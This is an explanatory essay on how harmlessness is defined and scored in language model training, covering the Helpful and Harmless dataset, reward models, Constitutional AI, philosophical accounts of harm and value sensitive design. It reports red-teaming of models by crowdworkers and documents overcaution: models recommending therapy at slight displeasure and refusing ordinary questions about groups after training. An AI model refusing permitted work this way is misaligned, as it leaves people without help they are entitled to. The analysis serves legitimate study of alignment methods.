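# Harmlessness in language model training: one score or many separate values

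## What is harmlessness in language model training?

Harmlessness is one of the qualities that developers train into language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A harmless model writes replies that neither hurt the reader nor help the reader hurt someone else. A reply can fail this standard by disclosing a private address, repeating a slur, explaining how to build a bomb, treating one group of people worse than another, or pushing a user toward a choice that the user should make independently. Developers have mostly combined these failures into a harmlessness score, a single number that measures how well a reply avoids every kind of harm, and have trained models to write replies that score well.

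The vocabulary comes from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell and colleagues (2021) set out to build a text assistant "aligned with human values, meaning that it is helpful, honest, and harmless". Helpful meant doing the task or answering the question, and honest meant giving accurate information. Harmless had a longer definition: the assistant should not offend or discriminate, should refuse to help with dangerous acts, and should take care when its advice touches on something sensitive. They also acknowledged that what counts as harmful varies with culture and context. When Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) summarized the three terms in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, they defined helpfulness and honesty in a line each but wrote only that harmlessness "encompasses a range of considerations".

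### From a word to a dataset

Training a model to be harmless requires examples of what that means. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected such examples at Anthropic for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, and researchers now call the result the Helpful and Harmless dataset. Bai and colleagues hired crowdworkers, people who do short online tasks for pay, for two kinds of job. In the helpfulness job, workers asked the model for assistance and, at each turn, picked the more helpful and honest of two replies. In the harmlessness job, workers attacked the model, a practice called red teaming. The instructions asked them to get it to say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things", such as toxic language or help with planning a bank robbery. At each turn they chose the more harmful of two replies, and the conversation continued from that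 reply.

Nobody gave the workers a definition of harm. Bai and colleagues wanted to test training methods, and they wrote that defining "harmless" was not their goal. They also hoped that the varied intuitions of many people would be as useful as a smaller, carefully checked dataset. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) described the red-teaming side of the same project in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*. They called harm "a complex and subjective concept" and left the judgment to the workers. This seems reasonable for a test of methods, but the lack of a definition matters more once other people train on the data. Chehbouni and colleagues, who later audited the dataset, counted more than 200 models trained on it.

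Bai and colleagues had practical reasons for collecting the worse reply. Showing two replies doubled a worker's chances of catching a bad one, and each choice produced a labeled comparison. In an early version, workers had to pick the less harmful reply while still trying to provoke harm, which some found confusing. Bai and colleagues later regretted collecting the worse replies. Because each conversation continued from the worse reply, the data held many examples of what to avoid and very few of a thoughtful answer to a harmful request. Flat refusals scored well and were easy to learn, and some early models recommended therapy to anyone who expressed the slightest displeasure. Bai and colleagues advise others to continue the conversation from the better reply.

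The harmlessness half of the data had about 44,000 comparisons, nearly all from the first round of collection. On a sample of about 320 comparisons, Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The sample came from both halves of the data, so we can't determine how much of the disagreement was about harm.

### Preference pairs and reward models

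Each of these comparisons is a preference pair: two replies to the same prompt, with a label saying which one is better or less harmful. Developers use many thousands of pairs to train a reward model, a second model that reads a prompt and a reply and returns a number, r. (Anthropic's papers call it a preference model.) The link between the numbers and the labels is the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns the scores of two replies into the probability that a person would prefer the first:

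P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Suppose a user asks for a former colleague's home address. Reply A declines and suggests writing to the colleague's employer, and reply B gives the address. An untrained or partly trained reward model might score A at 1.5 and B at 0.5. The difference r(B) − r(A) is −1, and exp(−1) is about 0.37, so the formula gives 1/(1 + 0.37), or a 73% chance that a person prefers A. The formula depends only on the difference between the scores, so scores of 11.5 and 10.5 would give the same result.

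Training then compares this prediction with the label. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the reply the worker preferred (Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, 2024, give the full formula in *More RLHF, More Trust?*). If the worker preferred A, the error is 0.31. If the worker preferred B, it is 1.31, and the training step changes the two scores more, and in the opposite direction. After enough pairs, the reward model can score replies that no person has seen.

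The label in this example records that A won, but not that privacy was the reason. A pair in which the losing reply contained a slur would enter the formula in the same way. Workers could indicate how strong their preference was, but Bai and colleagues used that information only to drop the weakest comparisons and weighted the rest equally.

The last step is reinforcement learning. The language model writes a reply, the reward model scores it, and the training procedure adjusts the language model to make high-scoring replies more likely. A small penalty discourages the language model from drifting far from where it started. The whole sequence is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Bai and colleagues used the raw score as the reward, but wrote that there was "no good reason" for this beyond earlier practice, and guessed that penalizing bad replies more heavily might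 work better.

The term "harmlessness score" comes from Ganguli and colleagues, who used it "for simplicity" to refer to the reward model's output. The name was a simplification because that reward model had also learned from the helpfulness pairs. The original Anthropic system therefore used one number to represent both helpfulness and every kind of harm.

### Written principles and AI feedback

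Later in 2022, Anthropic replaced the human labels for harmlessness with written principles that a model applies. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) used roughly ten principles, which they acknowledged choosing in a "fairly ad hoc" way. In the first stage, a model trained only to be helpful answers a harmful prompt, criticizes its answer in light of a principle, and rewrites it. The critique and rewrite can repeat several times, with principles drawn at random. The developers then train a model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, that model writes two replies to a harmful prompt, and an AI judge picks the better one according to a principle. The developers combine the resulting preference pairs with human pairs for helpfulness and train one reward model on both.

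Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to earlier ones that had learned from human harmlessness labels. The method is also more open, because anyone can read its ten principles, whereas tens of thousands of labels are too many to take in. But the principles still bundled different kinds of harm together. Under one of them, the model looks for ways in which a reply is "harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous, or illegal". In the paper's worked example, a user wants to break into a neighbor's wifi and the model at first obliges. The model then critiques its reply, identifying an invasion of privacy and possibly a crime. This critique is more specific than a crowdworker's click, but the training example leaves it out and keeps only the prompt and the rewritten answer.

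### Separate harms, separate remedies

Before the triad became common, researchers mostly worked on one harm at a time. Chehbouni and colleagues describe separate methods for finding, measuring and reducing stereotypical bias, toxicity and leaks of private data. They call the merged approach that followed a "safety bundle" and its arrival a paradigm shift.

Some benchmarks still test harms separately, and they measure them in very different ways. To test toxicity, Li and colleagues had models complete sentences that tend to draw out abuse, and an automatic detector rated the worst of five completions from 0 to 1. To test bias, they asked the models whether they agreed with 1,152 stereotyped statements and counted how often the answer was yes. In their privacy test, the user tells the model a personal detail, stresses that it is confidential, and then asks for it back. There is no obvious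 way to convert a toxicity rating, a share of yes answers and a rate of leaks to a common scale. A single harmlessness score requires such a conversion, which labelers supply implicitly when they choose the replies they prefer.

*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) is the fullest statement of the older approach, and it appeared in the same year as the triad. The report, written mainly by researchers at the AI lab DeepMind, lists 21 risks in six areas and identifies the source of each.

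| Risk area | Examples | Where the risk comes from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity | Stereotypes, hateful language, worse performance for some groups | Training text that contains harmful language and overrepresents some groups |
| Information hazards | Leaking private facts, or inferring them correctly | Private data in the training text, and the model's skill at inference |
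| Misinformation | Bad medical or legal advice | Statistical methods that separate true from false poorly |
| Malicious uses | Scams, disinformation, code for viruses or weapons | People who set out to cause harm |
| Human-computer interaction | Overreliance on a human-like system, manipulation | Training objectives and product design |
| Automation, access and environment | Energy use, worse jobs, unequal access | Wide use of the models, with unevenly spread benefits |

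A risk's origin matters because it suggests a remedy. If a model leaks a phone number, the number was probably in the training text, so developers can redact it there. They can also train with differential privacy, a family of techniques that limits how much a model retains about any one person's data, or restrict who may use the model. Redacting phone numbers would not reduce stereotypes. A crowdworker comparing two replies to one prompt would also miss some of the 21 risks, such as the model's energy use or its weaker performance in some languages, which shows up only across many conversations.

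Weidinger and colleagues also warned that reducing one kind of harm can increase another. In their example, efforts to reduce toxic speech can make a model perform worse for some social groups. This tension between harms differs from the better-known trade-off between harmlessness and helpfulness.

### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Training methods have changed a good deal since then, but the single score has mostly stayed. The clearest example comes from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI lab. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained one reward model for safety, on 106,000 prompts with replies labelled "safe" or "unsafe", and another for helpfulness. Helpfulness is no longer bundled with harmlessness, but the different harms still share one score.

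OpenAI's method for GPT-5 uses separate rules for each kind of harm but rates safety on a single scale. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) assign each safety-related prompt to a category, such as privacy, erotic content or illicit wrongdoing, and each category has its own written specification. A reward model then rates how well the reply follows the specification, from 0 to 1, and training multiplies this by a helpfulness rating on the same scale. A reply rated 0.5 for safety and 0.8 for helpfulness earns a reward of 0.4. A borderline breach of the privacy rules can therefore lower the reward as much as a borderline breach of the rules on erotic content.

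Research papers from 2026 also tend to give each reply a single safety score. In *ThinkSafe* (2026), the safety reward is the probability that a separate guard model assigns to the word "safe" rather than "unsafe". *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) uses an AI judge to check each reply against ten facets of safety, including dangerous medical claims and help with wrongdoing, but the reply still receives one of three values: −1 if unsafe, 1.25 if safe, and 2.5 if safe and friendly. The reward model in *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) takes a written safety policy as input and returns a single number based on that policy, which developers can change without retraining the model.

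There is less evidence about the newest commercial models. Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles*, reported that the company was moving away from a simple list of principles. According to Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, Anthropic uses the document directly in training, including to rank replies. Developers could derive such a ranking as easily from several scores as from one. In September 2026 OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as better both at responding safely to unsafe requests and at avoiding needless refusals, but these results don't show how many rewards were used in training. One safety score is probably still normal in published training methods, though it is based on increasingly detailed written guidance.

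In value sensitive design, designers identify the human values at stake in a technology and look for tensions among them. Applying this approach to these methods would mean asking whether a single harmlessness score hides cases in which reducing one harm increases another. If it does, can detailed harm taxonomies, separate rewards or written rules reveal those cases?

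## Why name privacy, fairness, physical safety, autonomy and offense separately?

There is a long tradition in philosophy and law of treating privacy, fairness, physical safety, autonomy and offense as different in kind. If they are, combining them into a single harmlessness score loses information. A person can lose privacy without knowing it, which is not true of taking offense. Unfair treatment is often apparent only when compared with how someone else was treated. Autonomy sometimes determines which of the other harms should count.

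### Harm and offense

The usual starting point is *On Liberty* (1859), in which the English philosopher John Stuart Mill asked when society may force an adult to do something or to stop. His answer, now called the harm principle, was that the only good reason is "to prevent harm to others". Neither the adult's own good nor other people's dislike of what the adult says or does is enough. Mill thought that a newspaper should be free to claim that corn dealers starve the poor, but that the state may punish someone who says the same thing to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house, because injury is more likely there.

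Mill never defined harm very precisely, but the American legal philosopher Joel Feinberg did in *Harm to Others* (1984), the first of four volumes on what the criminal law may forbid. He defined harm as a setback to someone's interests, the things that person has a stake in, such as health, property or reputation. He thought the law should concern itself only with setbacks that are also wrongs, so a shop that loses customers to a better shop has no complaint. In *Offense to Others* (1985), Feinberg defined offense as a disliked mental state, such as disgust, shame or annoyance, that someone else wrongfully causes. His main example is an imaginary bus ride on which the other passengers do one revolting thing after another. A traveler who sits through it is miserable, but may well get off with health, money and prospects unchanged.

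If a chatbot gives out a former colleague's home address, it harms the colleague's interests even if the colleague never hears about it, whereas a crude joke offends only people who encounter it. Feinberg thought that lawmakers should treat offense much as they treat a nuisance like noise, weighing how intense it is, how long it lasts and how easily people could avoid it against the value of the conduct. Asking how easily people could avoid the content would make little sense for bomb instructions, because the people at risk are not the ones reading them.

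The border between fairness and offense is disputed. In *The Harm in Hate Speech* (2012), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argued that hate speech damages its targets' standing as equal members of society, and that this is an injury regardless of how anyone feels about it. If Waldron is right, a slur is partly a matter of fairness, while a rude joke about a politician remains a matter of offense.

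Physical safety is the clearest case of harm in Feinberg's sense, since people without health and bodily security can pursue few other goals. Fairness is often comparative. Feinberg's earlier essay *Noncomparative Justice* (1974) separates judgments that depend only on the facts about one person from judgments that depend on how others fare. Punishing an innocent person is unjust no matter what happens to anyone else, but a low wage may be unjust only because a colleague earns more for the same work. Similarly, a chatbot might give a woman cautious but reasonable advice about asking for a raise, which becomes a problem only when a man with the same question gets bolder advice.

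### Autonomy as a limit on preventing harm

Autonomy fits least well into a list of harms. Mill imagined a man about to cross an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, a bystander may pull him back, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. But if the bridge is merely risky, the bystander should warn him and let him decide, unless the person crossing is a child or can't think clearly.

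Adding up harms can give a different answer from Mill's. Suppose an experienced climber asks for details of a dangerous solo route. A full answer with a warning scores 3 points for expected injury and none for lost autonomy. A refusal scores 1 point for injury, because the climber may go anyway, and 1 for lost autonomy. The refusal has the lower total, 2 instead of 3, so it is chosen. On Mill's view, the injury points should not be counted, because the risk falls on the climber, who has accepted it. A developer could give autonomy more weight, but a large enough risk would still outweigh it.

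Mill was writing about force, however, and a chatbot that declines to answer doesn't force anyone to do anything, since the climber can still buy a guidebook. His argument therefore applies only by analogy, though withholding information does make it harder for someone to plan and act. In *Harm to Self* (1986), Feinberg accepted interference with a dangerous choice if the choice is not voluntary enough, or if someone needs time to find out whether it is. A chatbot often can't tell whether it is talking to a competent adult, a child or a person in crisis. This is a fairly strong reason for caution that is consistent with respect for autonomy.

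### Privacy as several problems

Even a single name on the list can cover many different problems. In *A Taxonomy of Privacy* (2006), the American legal scholar Daniel Solove identified 16 privacy problems and sorted them into four groups. The first group involves collecting information, through surveillance or interrogation. The second involves processing it, and includes aggregation (combining scattered facts about a person), secondary use (using data for a purpose the person never agreed to), identification, poor security, and excluding people from knowledge of their own records.

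Solove's third group concerns the spread of information: breach of confidentiality, disclosure, exposure, increased accessibility, blackmail, appropriation of someone's identity, and distortion. The fourth group consists of intrusion on someone's peace and what Solove called decisional interference, meaning government involvement in private decisions such as whether to use contraception. Decisional interference could equally go under autonomy, so the named values sometimes overlap.

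These problems need different remedies, and the remedies can conflict. If a chatbot gives a false account of a private person's divorce, that is distortion, but correcting it with the true story would be disclosure. Aggregation, which means compiling facts about a person into a profile, is harder to catch because every fact may already be public. A model that has learned never to reveal secrets could still compile one.

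### How value sensitive design works

Value sensitive design is a way of keeping such distinctions in view while building a technology. It dates from the 1990s, according to *About VSD*, a page on its website. In the standard account, *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems* (2006), Friedman, Kahn and Borning define a value as "what a person or group of people consider important in life". Their examples include friendship, clean air and morning tea, but the approach concentrates on ethical values, which concern fairness, justice, human welfare and virtue. They also hold that facts alone do not determine what is valuable.

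The work has three parts, which designers repeat and use to revise one another:

- **Conceptual investigations** establish whom the technology affects, which values are at stake and what each value means. They cover direct stakeholders, who use the system, and indirect stakeholders, whom it affects although they never use it. Designers of medical records systems, for example, have often thought about doctors and insurers and neglected the patients.
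- **Empirical investigations** use interviews, surveys, experiments and other methods of social science. Researchers might ask how people rank competing values, or whether they act as they say they do.
- **Technical investigations** examine how the features of a system help or hinder a value, and then design better ones. In a video link between offices, for instance, a blurred picture favors each worker's privacy, and a sharp one favors the group's awareness of who is in.

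Researchers in an early project on web cookies divided informed consent into five criteria: disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and agreement. They then checked how well two browsers, Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer, met them between 1995 and 1999. The browsers had become better at showing users that cookies existed, but they still gave no information about the possible harms and benefits of a particular cookie, and they still accepted all cookies by default. An overall rating would probably have shown steady improvement and hidden these gaps.

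The team next redesigned the Mozilla browser. After trials, they added a sixth criterion, minimal distraction, because people who are constantly asked for consent start to answer without thinking. Too many consent requests can therefore undermine consent.

### The list of values

Friedman, Kahn and Borning list 13 values that often matter in designing computer systems. The definitions below are shortened, and the last column shows the nearest of the five harms.

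| Value | Short definition | Nearest of the five |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human welfare | Physical, material and psychological well-being | Physical safety |
| Ownership and property | The right to possess, use, manage, profit from and bequeath an object or information | |
| Privacy | A person's claim to decide what information about them reaches others | Privacy |
| Freedom from bias | Absence of systematic unfairness to individuals or groups | Fairness |
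| Universal usability | Making everyone a successful user of the technology | |
| Trust | Expectations between people who can show good will, feel vulnerable and experience betrayal | |
| Autonomy | The ability to decide, plan and act toward one's own goals | Autonomy |
| Informed consent | Voluntary agreement by a competent person who understands what is involved | |
| Accountability | The ability to trace actions to the person or institution responsible | |
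| Courtesy | Politeness and consideration | Offense |
| Identity | A person's understanding of who they are over time | |
| Calmness | A peaceful and composed state of mind | |
| Environmental sustainability | Meeting present needs without compromising future generations | |

The list names privacy and autonomy, and it includes fairness as freedom from bias. Physical safety falls under human welfare, which also covers money and mental health. Offense has no entry of its own, although AI harm taxonomies usually have a category for offensive or hateful content. Courtesy is the nearest match, but not a very close one, because it concerns how someone behaves rather than how someone else feels. A polite essay against a religion may deeply offend believers, and a rude reply may amuse its reader. Psychological well-being and calmness also overlap with offense.

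Courtesy was also a late addition. It is not among the 12 values in *Value Sensitive Design*, a June 2003 draft by Friedman, Kahn and Borning. The draft says the 12 have "a distinctive claim on resources in the design process", while the later version calls the list a heuristic, meaning an aid for thinking of values designers might otherwise overlook. Both versions say that the list is incomplete and that some values overlap, but they list each value separately because each has its own language and concepts in its field.

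To use the list, designers write down the benefits and harms for each stakeholder group, match them to values and look for conflicts. Friedman, Kahn and Borning say designers should usually treat a conflict as a constraint on the design rather than a choice between values. In one of their examples, an elderly parent objects to home video monitoring because the family would see who visits, though the parent doesn't mind them knowing that someone has visited. The family is concerned about the parent's welfare, and the parent about privacy. A system that reported a visit without showing the visitor's face might satisfy both, but a designer who knew only that the parent disliked the camera would have little reason to think of it.

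### The office display study

In the best-known demonstration of the method, researchers at the University of Washington put a high-definition camera on the roof of a campus building, pointed it at a plaza with a fountain, and showed the live picture on a 50-inch screen in an office. Many people work in rooms without windows, and the researchers expected the view to help the person indoors. The conceptual investigation then identified a group of indirect stakeholders, the people who walked past the fountain and appeared on the screen without knowing it.

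The benefit was less certain than the researchers had hoped. *A Plasma Display Window?* (Kahn, Friedman and colleagues, 2008) compared three groups of 30 people in the same office. One had a real window, one had the screen and one faced a blank wall. After mild stress, heart rates recovered faster with the window than with the wall, but the screen did no better than the wall. The Center for Health Design (2015) summarized the experiment's limits. The researchers couldn't assign people at random, because the screen was hard to install and remove, and only the real window let in daylight.

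Evidence of a benefit comes mainly from users' reports. Friedman, Freier and colleagues put screens in seven inside offices for *Office Window of the Future?* and followed the occupants for 16 weeks. The occupants reported greater well-being, clearer thinking and a stronger connection to nature and to other people. They also worried about the privacy of the people on camera.

Friedman, Kahn and colleagues (2006) surveyed 750 people in the plaza for *The Watcher and the Watched*. They first described the camera and asked how people felt, without mentioning privacy. About 85% picked at least one neutral word, such as "curious" or "so what?", 28% picked a negative one and 14% a positive one. When asked directly about privacy, 22% said the display violated theirs. Finally, the researchers listed seven places where the picture might appear and asked whether each was all right. The table gives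 the percentage who said it was not.

| Where the live picture appears | Men | Women | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Office with a window, same building | 19 | 28 | 24 |
| Office without a window, same building | 21 | 35 | 28 |
| One apartment half a mile away | 37 | 59 | 47 |
| One apartment in Tokyo | 35 | 57 | 46 |
| Thousands of local homes | 32 | 52 | 42 |
| Thousands of homes in Tokyo | 34 | 55 | 44 |
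| Millions of homes worldwide | 33 | 54 | 43 |

Overall, 45% accepted all seven uses, 16% rejected all seven, and 39% gave mixed answers. So 55% objected to at least one use of the camera, although people had mostly responded to it with neutral words at the start.

The researchers also interviewed 120 people, in four groups of 30 with equal numbers of men and women. One group was in the plaza and another was in the office with the screen. The other two imagined the screen while sitting in the same office, one with a real window and the other with a covered one. At most 7% of the men watching the screen objected to any of the seven uses, compared with 13% to 40% of the men in the plaza, depending on the use. Women objected about equally often in both places. Men who only imagined the screen objected more than men who had it in front of them. The University of Washington's *When it comes to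 privacy, gender matters* (2006) reported a similar pattern in a follow-up study in Stockholm.

### What the separate names revealed

The interviewers asked people for their reasons and sorted these into ten categories, including privacy, informed consent, welfare, property and fairness. Separate names were most useful here. Women watching the screen cited informed consent in 61% of their objections and privacy in 8%. Men in the plaza cited privacy in 37% and consent in 22%. Averaged over the three groups with enough objections to analyze, consent came to 38% and privacy to about 20%. (The article's text gives 29% for privacy, which doesn't match its table.) These figures come from few people and the researchers ran no significance tests on them, so they are suggestive at best.

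People's reasons for objecting affect what a designer should change. Someone who objects to the lack of consent might accept the camera if there were a clear sign. In the survey, only 36% of those who saw a privacy violation thought it would still be one with a sign in place. A sign would not help someone who objects to strangers watching. Depending on the group, 53% to 93% of interviewees also opposed recording, and one worried that an embarrassing moment could end up on the internet. In Solove's terms, live viewing is surveillance and the embarrassing clip is exposure, and a ban on recording would address only the clip.

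Privacy and physical safety also conflicted, because a larger audience reduces privacy but may make people safer. Among the people with mixed answers, 80% objected to one nearby apartment receiving the picture, but only 66% objected to thousands of local homes receiving it. The interviews suggested that this was because a single nearby watcher might be a stalker, while a large audience includes people who could help in an emergency. A designer who measured only overall discomfort would have seen objections fall as the audience grew, and might have concluded that wide broadcasting was more private.

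Friedman and colleagues interpret the difference between men and women similarly. They suggest that women feel more vulnerable to physical and psychological harm in public, and keep this concern even when they are the ones watching. This is plausible, but the study didn't test it directly.

A skeptic could say the researchers found privacy concerns because they asked about privacy. Friedman and colleagues partly accept this. Their questions drew attention to privacy and not to security, so they say the results may be an upper limit on people's concern. But they also point out that the first questions didn't mention privacy, that many people said there was no violation, and that men and women answered the same questions differently. The wording could have inflated the overall level of concern, but it doesn't easily explain why the men's answers depended on whether they were watching or being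 watched.

### Objections to a fixed list

Once researchers have a list of values, they may stop looking for others. Le Dantec, Poole and Wyche argued in *Values as Lived Experience* (2009) that a ready-made classification steers designers toward the values it contains, and that designers should begin with how people in a particular place express what matters to them. Bednar and Spiekermann, in *Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy*, extend this objection to the many lists of AI principles that companies and governments have published. They add that such lists mostly concern avoiding harm and neglect the good a technology might do.

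Borning helped write the original list but later criticized it. In *Next Steps for Value Sensitive Design* (2012), Borning and Muller argued that the approach claimed too much when it described some values as universal. They wanted authors to explain the context a list came from and to make participants' and researchers' voices more prominent. A list written by a few academics in Seattle may suit other places less well.

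Manders-Huits made nearly the opposite criticism in *What Values in Design?* (2011), that value sensitive design has too little moral theory. She argued that it leaves the concept of a value vague, has no clear method for identifying stakeholders, risks treating what people happen to want as what is right, and has no ethical theory for deciding between conflicting values. The last problem seems the most serious for a model developer, who may know that a reply protects one person's privacy but makes another person less safe, and still not know which reply to train toward.

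Defenders reply that the list was presented from the start only as a prompt, and that the accompanying claim about universal values covered only some values and allowed for differences in practice. Inuit families in an igloo, for example, protect privacy through customs rather than separate rooms. Defenders also argue that cultures tend to look more alike when a value is described abstractly than when it is described concretely.

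The approach can also combine fixed values with open ones. *About VSD* distinguishes the designers' own values, the values that a technology explicitly supports, and the values of stakeholders. For example, the developers of UrbanSim, a program that simulates how a city might grow over 20 years or more, committed to fairness, accountability and democracy. They left other values, such as affordable housing, property rights and short commutes, for residents to weigh, and built an interface in which residents could choose the measures that mattered to them. This answers Le Dantec, Poole and Wyche fairly well, although someone still has to choose which measures to offer.

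The reply to Manders-Huits is weaker. According to Bednar and Spiekermann, a 2019 book by Friedman and Hendry describes value sensitive design as open to any ethical theory and leaves the choice to designers. That makes the approach flexible, but it doesn't settle any conflicts. In *Eight grand challenges for value sensitive design from the 2016 Lorentz workshop*, Friedman, Harbers and colleagues (2021) list how to prioritize values and handle tensions between them as open problems. They also concede that the field has not directly addressed power, including researchers' power to decide which stakeholders are heard.

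### Finding values without a list

Bednar and Spiekermann tested an alternative. They gave 71 master's students in information systems about six hours of teaching on three ethical theories, then asked them to look for values using the theories instead of a list. Of the 71, 24 analyzed a smart teddy bear, 12 analyzed an app for bicycle couriers, and 35 worked in pairs or similar small teams on a real telemedicine platform.

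Each student then answered three questions in the same order. The utilitarian question was what all the consequences of widespread use would be for everyone affected. The virtue ethics question was how the technology might change people's character. The deontological (duty-based) question was which of the student's own principles the technology would support or harm if those principles were universal laws.

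The students produced 1,471 ideas, of which 1,264 concerned values or virtues. The researchers sorted these into 113 kinds: 41 instrumental values, such as ease of use, 25 values that are good in themselves, such as health, and 47 virtues. Of the 1,264 ideas, 583 came from the utilitarian question, 386 from virtue ethics and 295 from deontology. Nearly half of the utilitarian ideas were instrumental values, two thirds of the virtue ethics ideas were virtues, and deontology had the largest share of values that are good in themselves, including equality and freedom.

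Bednar and Spiekermann compared the results with 11 themes that recur in 84 policy documents on AI. The students covered all 11 for every product, except that they missed transparency for the teddy bear and environmental sustainability for the telemedicine platform. They also found much that the themes leave out, such as a child's courage or a doctor's patience.

Of the five harms discussed here, privacy came up most reliably. For every product, at least half of the participants raised it under both the utilitarian and the deontological questions. Safety was common for the teddy bear, and fairness for the courier app and the telemedicine platform. None of the frequently named values corresponds to offense, though kindness, which is close to courtesy, was the most common virtue for the teddy bear. Bednar and Spiekermann suspect that privacy and health came up so often partly because the media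 discuss them so much, which would mean that people's answers reflect ideas they already had even when they aren't given a list.

The experiment shows that people can find many values without a list, but it doesn't show that they find more than they would with one, because no group worked from a list. No group worked without a theory either, so some of the variety may come from asking three different questions. The fixed order of the theories is a smaller problem. Deontology came last, when students had already used up many of their ideas, but it also produced the fewest ideas in a pilot study where it came second.

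One gap in the results is a reason to use lists. The students said very little about the environment, which Bednar and Spiekermann found striking given how much public debate there was about it. Environmental sustainability is one of the 13 values in Friedman, Kahn and Borning's table, so a student who had checked a finished analysis against the table would have come across it. Designers could therefore ask open questions first and consult a list afterwards, which would reduce the risk that the list narrows what they look for.

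## What did annotators treat as harmful in the best-known dataset?

The crowdworkers who labeled Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset picked the more harmful of two replies without saying why, so one has to read what they wrote and chose to find out what they treated as harmful. Chehbouni and colleagues did this in the audit that named the "safety bundle". They sorted the prompts by topic, labeled a sample of replies by hand, trained three models on the data and surveyed 100 papers that cite it. They concluded that the dataset combines problems with little in common, and that training on it can cause new harms, such as models refusing ordinary questions about some groups of people.

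### The prompts

The workers had no definition of harm, so the prompts they wrote to provoke it show what they thought the word meant. Chehbouni and colleagues converted each prompt into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then grouped similar prompts using k-means, a standard clustering method. They named the ten groups as follows.

| Topic | Example of a worker's prompt |
| --- | --- |
| Racist language | A question that assumes all Black people deal drugs |
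| Theft | How to rob a gas station |
| Other illegal activities | How to make a fake vaccine card |
| Harmful pranks | How to get a dog high |
| Offensive language | A request for the worst words the model knows |
| Sexual content | A proposition addressed to the model |
| Privacy | The home address of an actor or a senator |
| Violence | How to drug someone at a bar |
| Drugs | How to make ecstasy |
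| Irrelevant | What noises dinosaurs made |

K-means produces as many groups as the researcher asks for, so the number ten has no special meaning. The audit also doesn't report how many prompts are in each group, so readers can't tell how much of the harmlessness score is about privacy and how much is about slurs.

Of the five harms discussed earlier, privacy has its own group, and violence, drugs and some of the pranks concern physical safety. Fairness and offense are hard to tell apart, because a racist question could belong under either. No group concerns autonomy, perhaps because of how Anthropic collected the data. A worker can ask for a drug recipe in one line, but can't easily ask a model to manipulate them.

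The last group is odd. Besides the dinosaurs, it includes one worker's question about whether time flows only forward. Some of these prompts may have been meant to open a longer conversation, but Chehbouni and colleagues point out that they would not lead a model to write anything harmful. The subjects that other workers treated as harmful ranged from farts and alphabet soup to rape.

### The preferred replies

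The workers marked the worse reply, so the other one counts as preferred, and developers train models to write more like it. Chehbouni and colleagues read 400 conversations to develop categories, then labeled about 4,200 preferred replies, a random tenth of the harmlessness data. They accepted the workers' ideas of what was harmful and checked only how the model had responded.

They found 11.8% of the preferred replies acceptable, meaning the model declined for safety reasons or explained what was wrong with the request. In one of these, a user calls old people dirty and a burden, and the model answers that this sounds unfair and offers to talk about it. Another 44.5% were unhelpful, meaning they were harmless only because the model failed to give a proper answer. For example, when asked for a list of perverse words, one model returned a placeholder where a word should have been.

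The remaining 43.7% were harmful. In one pair, a detective wants to frame a homeless man for murder. The preferred reply asks whether the detective has any homeless friends to choose from, and the rejected reply suggests also accusing the man of an earlier killing. The worker reasonably chose the less harmful reply. Chehbouni and colleagues call this an "illusion of choice", because anyone who reads the label as "harmless" will mistake the lesser of two harms for a good answer.

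Most items in the sample got a label from only one auditor. The auditors labeled 400 items a second time, and the totals for each category hardly changed. (The second set of totals adds up to 413, so at least one is wrong.) Agreement on individual items was only moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.50, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Given these totals, the two labels matched on about 70% of items. The auditors were careful readers who had worked out the categories together, but they still often disagreed about what was harmful. In one case, a model gave a lukewarm opinion of the Black Lives Matter movement, which one person found harmful and another acceptable. The overall percentages are therefore more trustworthy than any single label.

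### How equal weights erase severity

The dataset doesn't record how serious each harm is, and the Bradley-Terry formula can't supply this because it uses only the scores and the label. Suppose a partly trained reward model scores the preferred reply 0.5 higher in two pairs, one about alphabet soup and one about drugging someone at a bar. In both pairs, the formula gives the preferred reply a 62% chance of being chosen, the error is 0.47, and the training step pushes the scores apart equally hard.

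Each topic's influence on the reward model then depends on how often it appears rather than how severe it is. If workers wrote three times as many prompts about swear words as about drugging people, swear words would have roughly three times the influence, although nobody decided that they matter more. Chehbouni and colleagues make a similar complaint about using the dataset as a benchmark, where a model gets as much credit for handling a silly prompt as a dangerous one.

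### What models learned from the data

To see how the dataset affects models, Chehbouni and colleagues trained GPT-2 large, Pythia 2.8B and OPT 2.7B on three versions of it. The first contained only the helpfulness pairs, and the second was the full dataset of 160,800 training pairs. For the third, they removed every pair whose prompt contained any of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "young", leaving 154,076 pairs, about 96% of the total.

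Each model first learned to imitate the preferred replies. The auditors then applied direct preference optimization, or DPO, which needs no separate reward model. DPO derives a reply's score from the language model's own probabilities:

r = β × ln(probability now / probability before DPO)

The scores go into the Bradley-Terry formula as usual, with β set to 0.1 here. If training has doubled the probability of the preferred reply and halved that of the other, their scores are 0.07 and −0.07, and the formula gives the preferred reply a 53% chance of winning.

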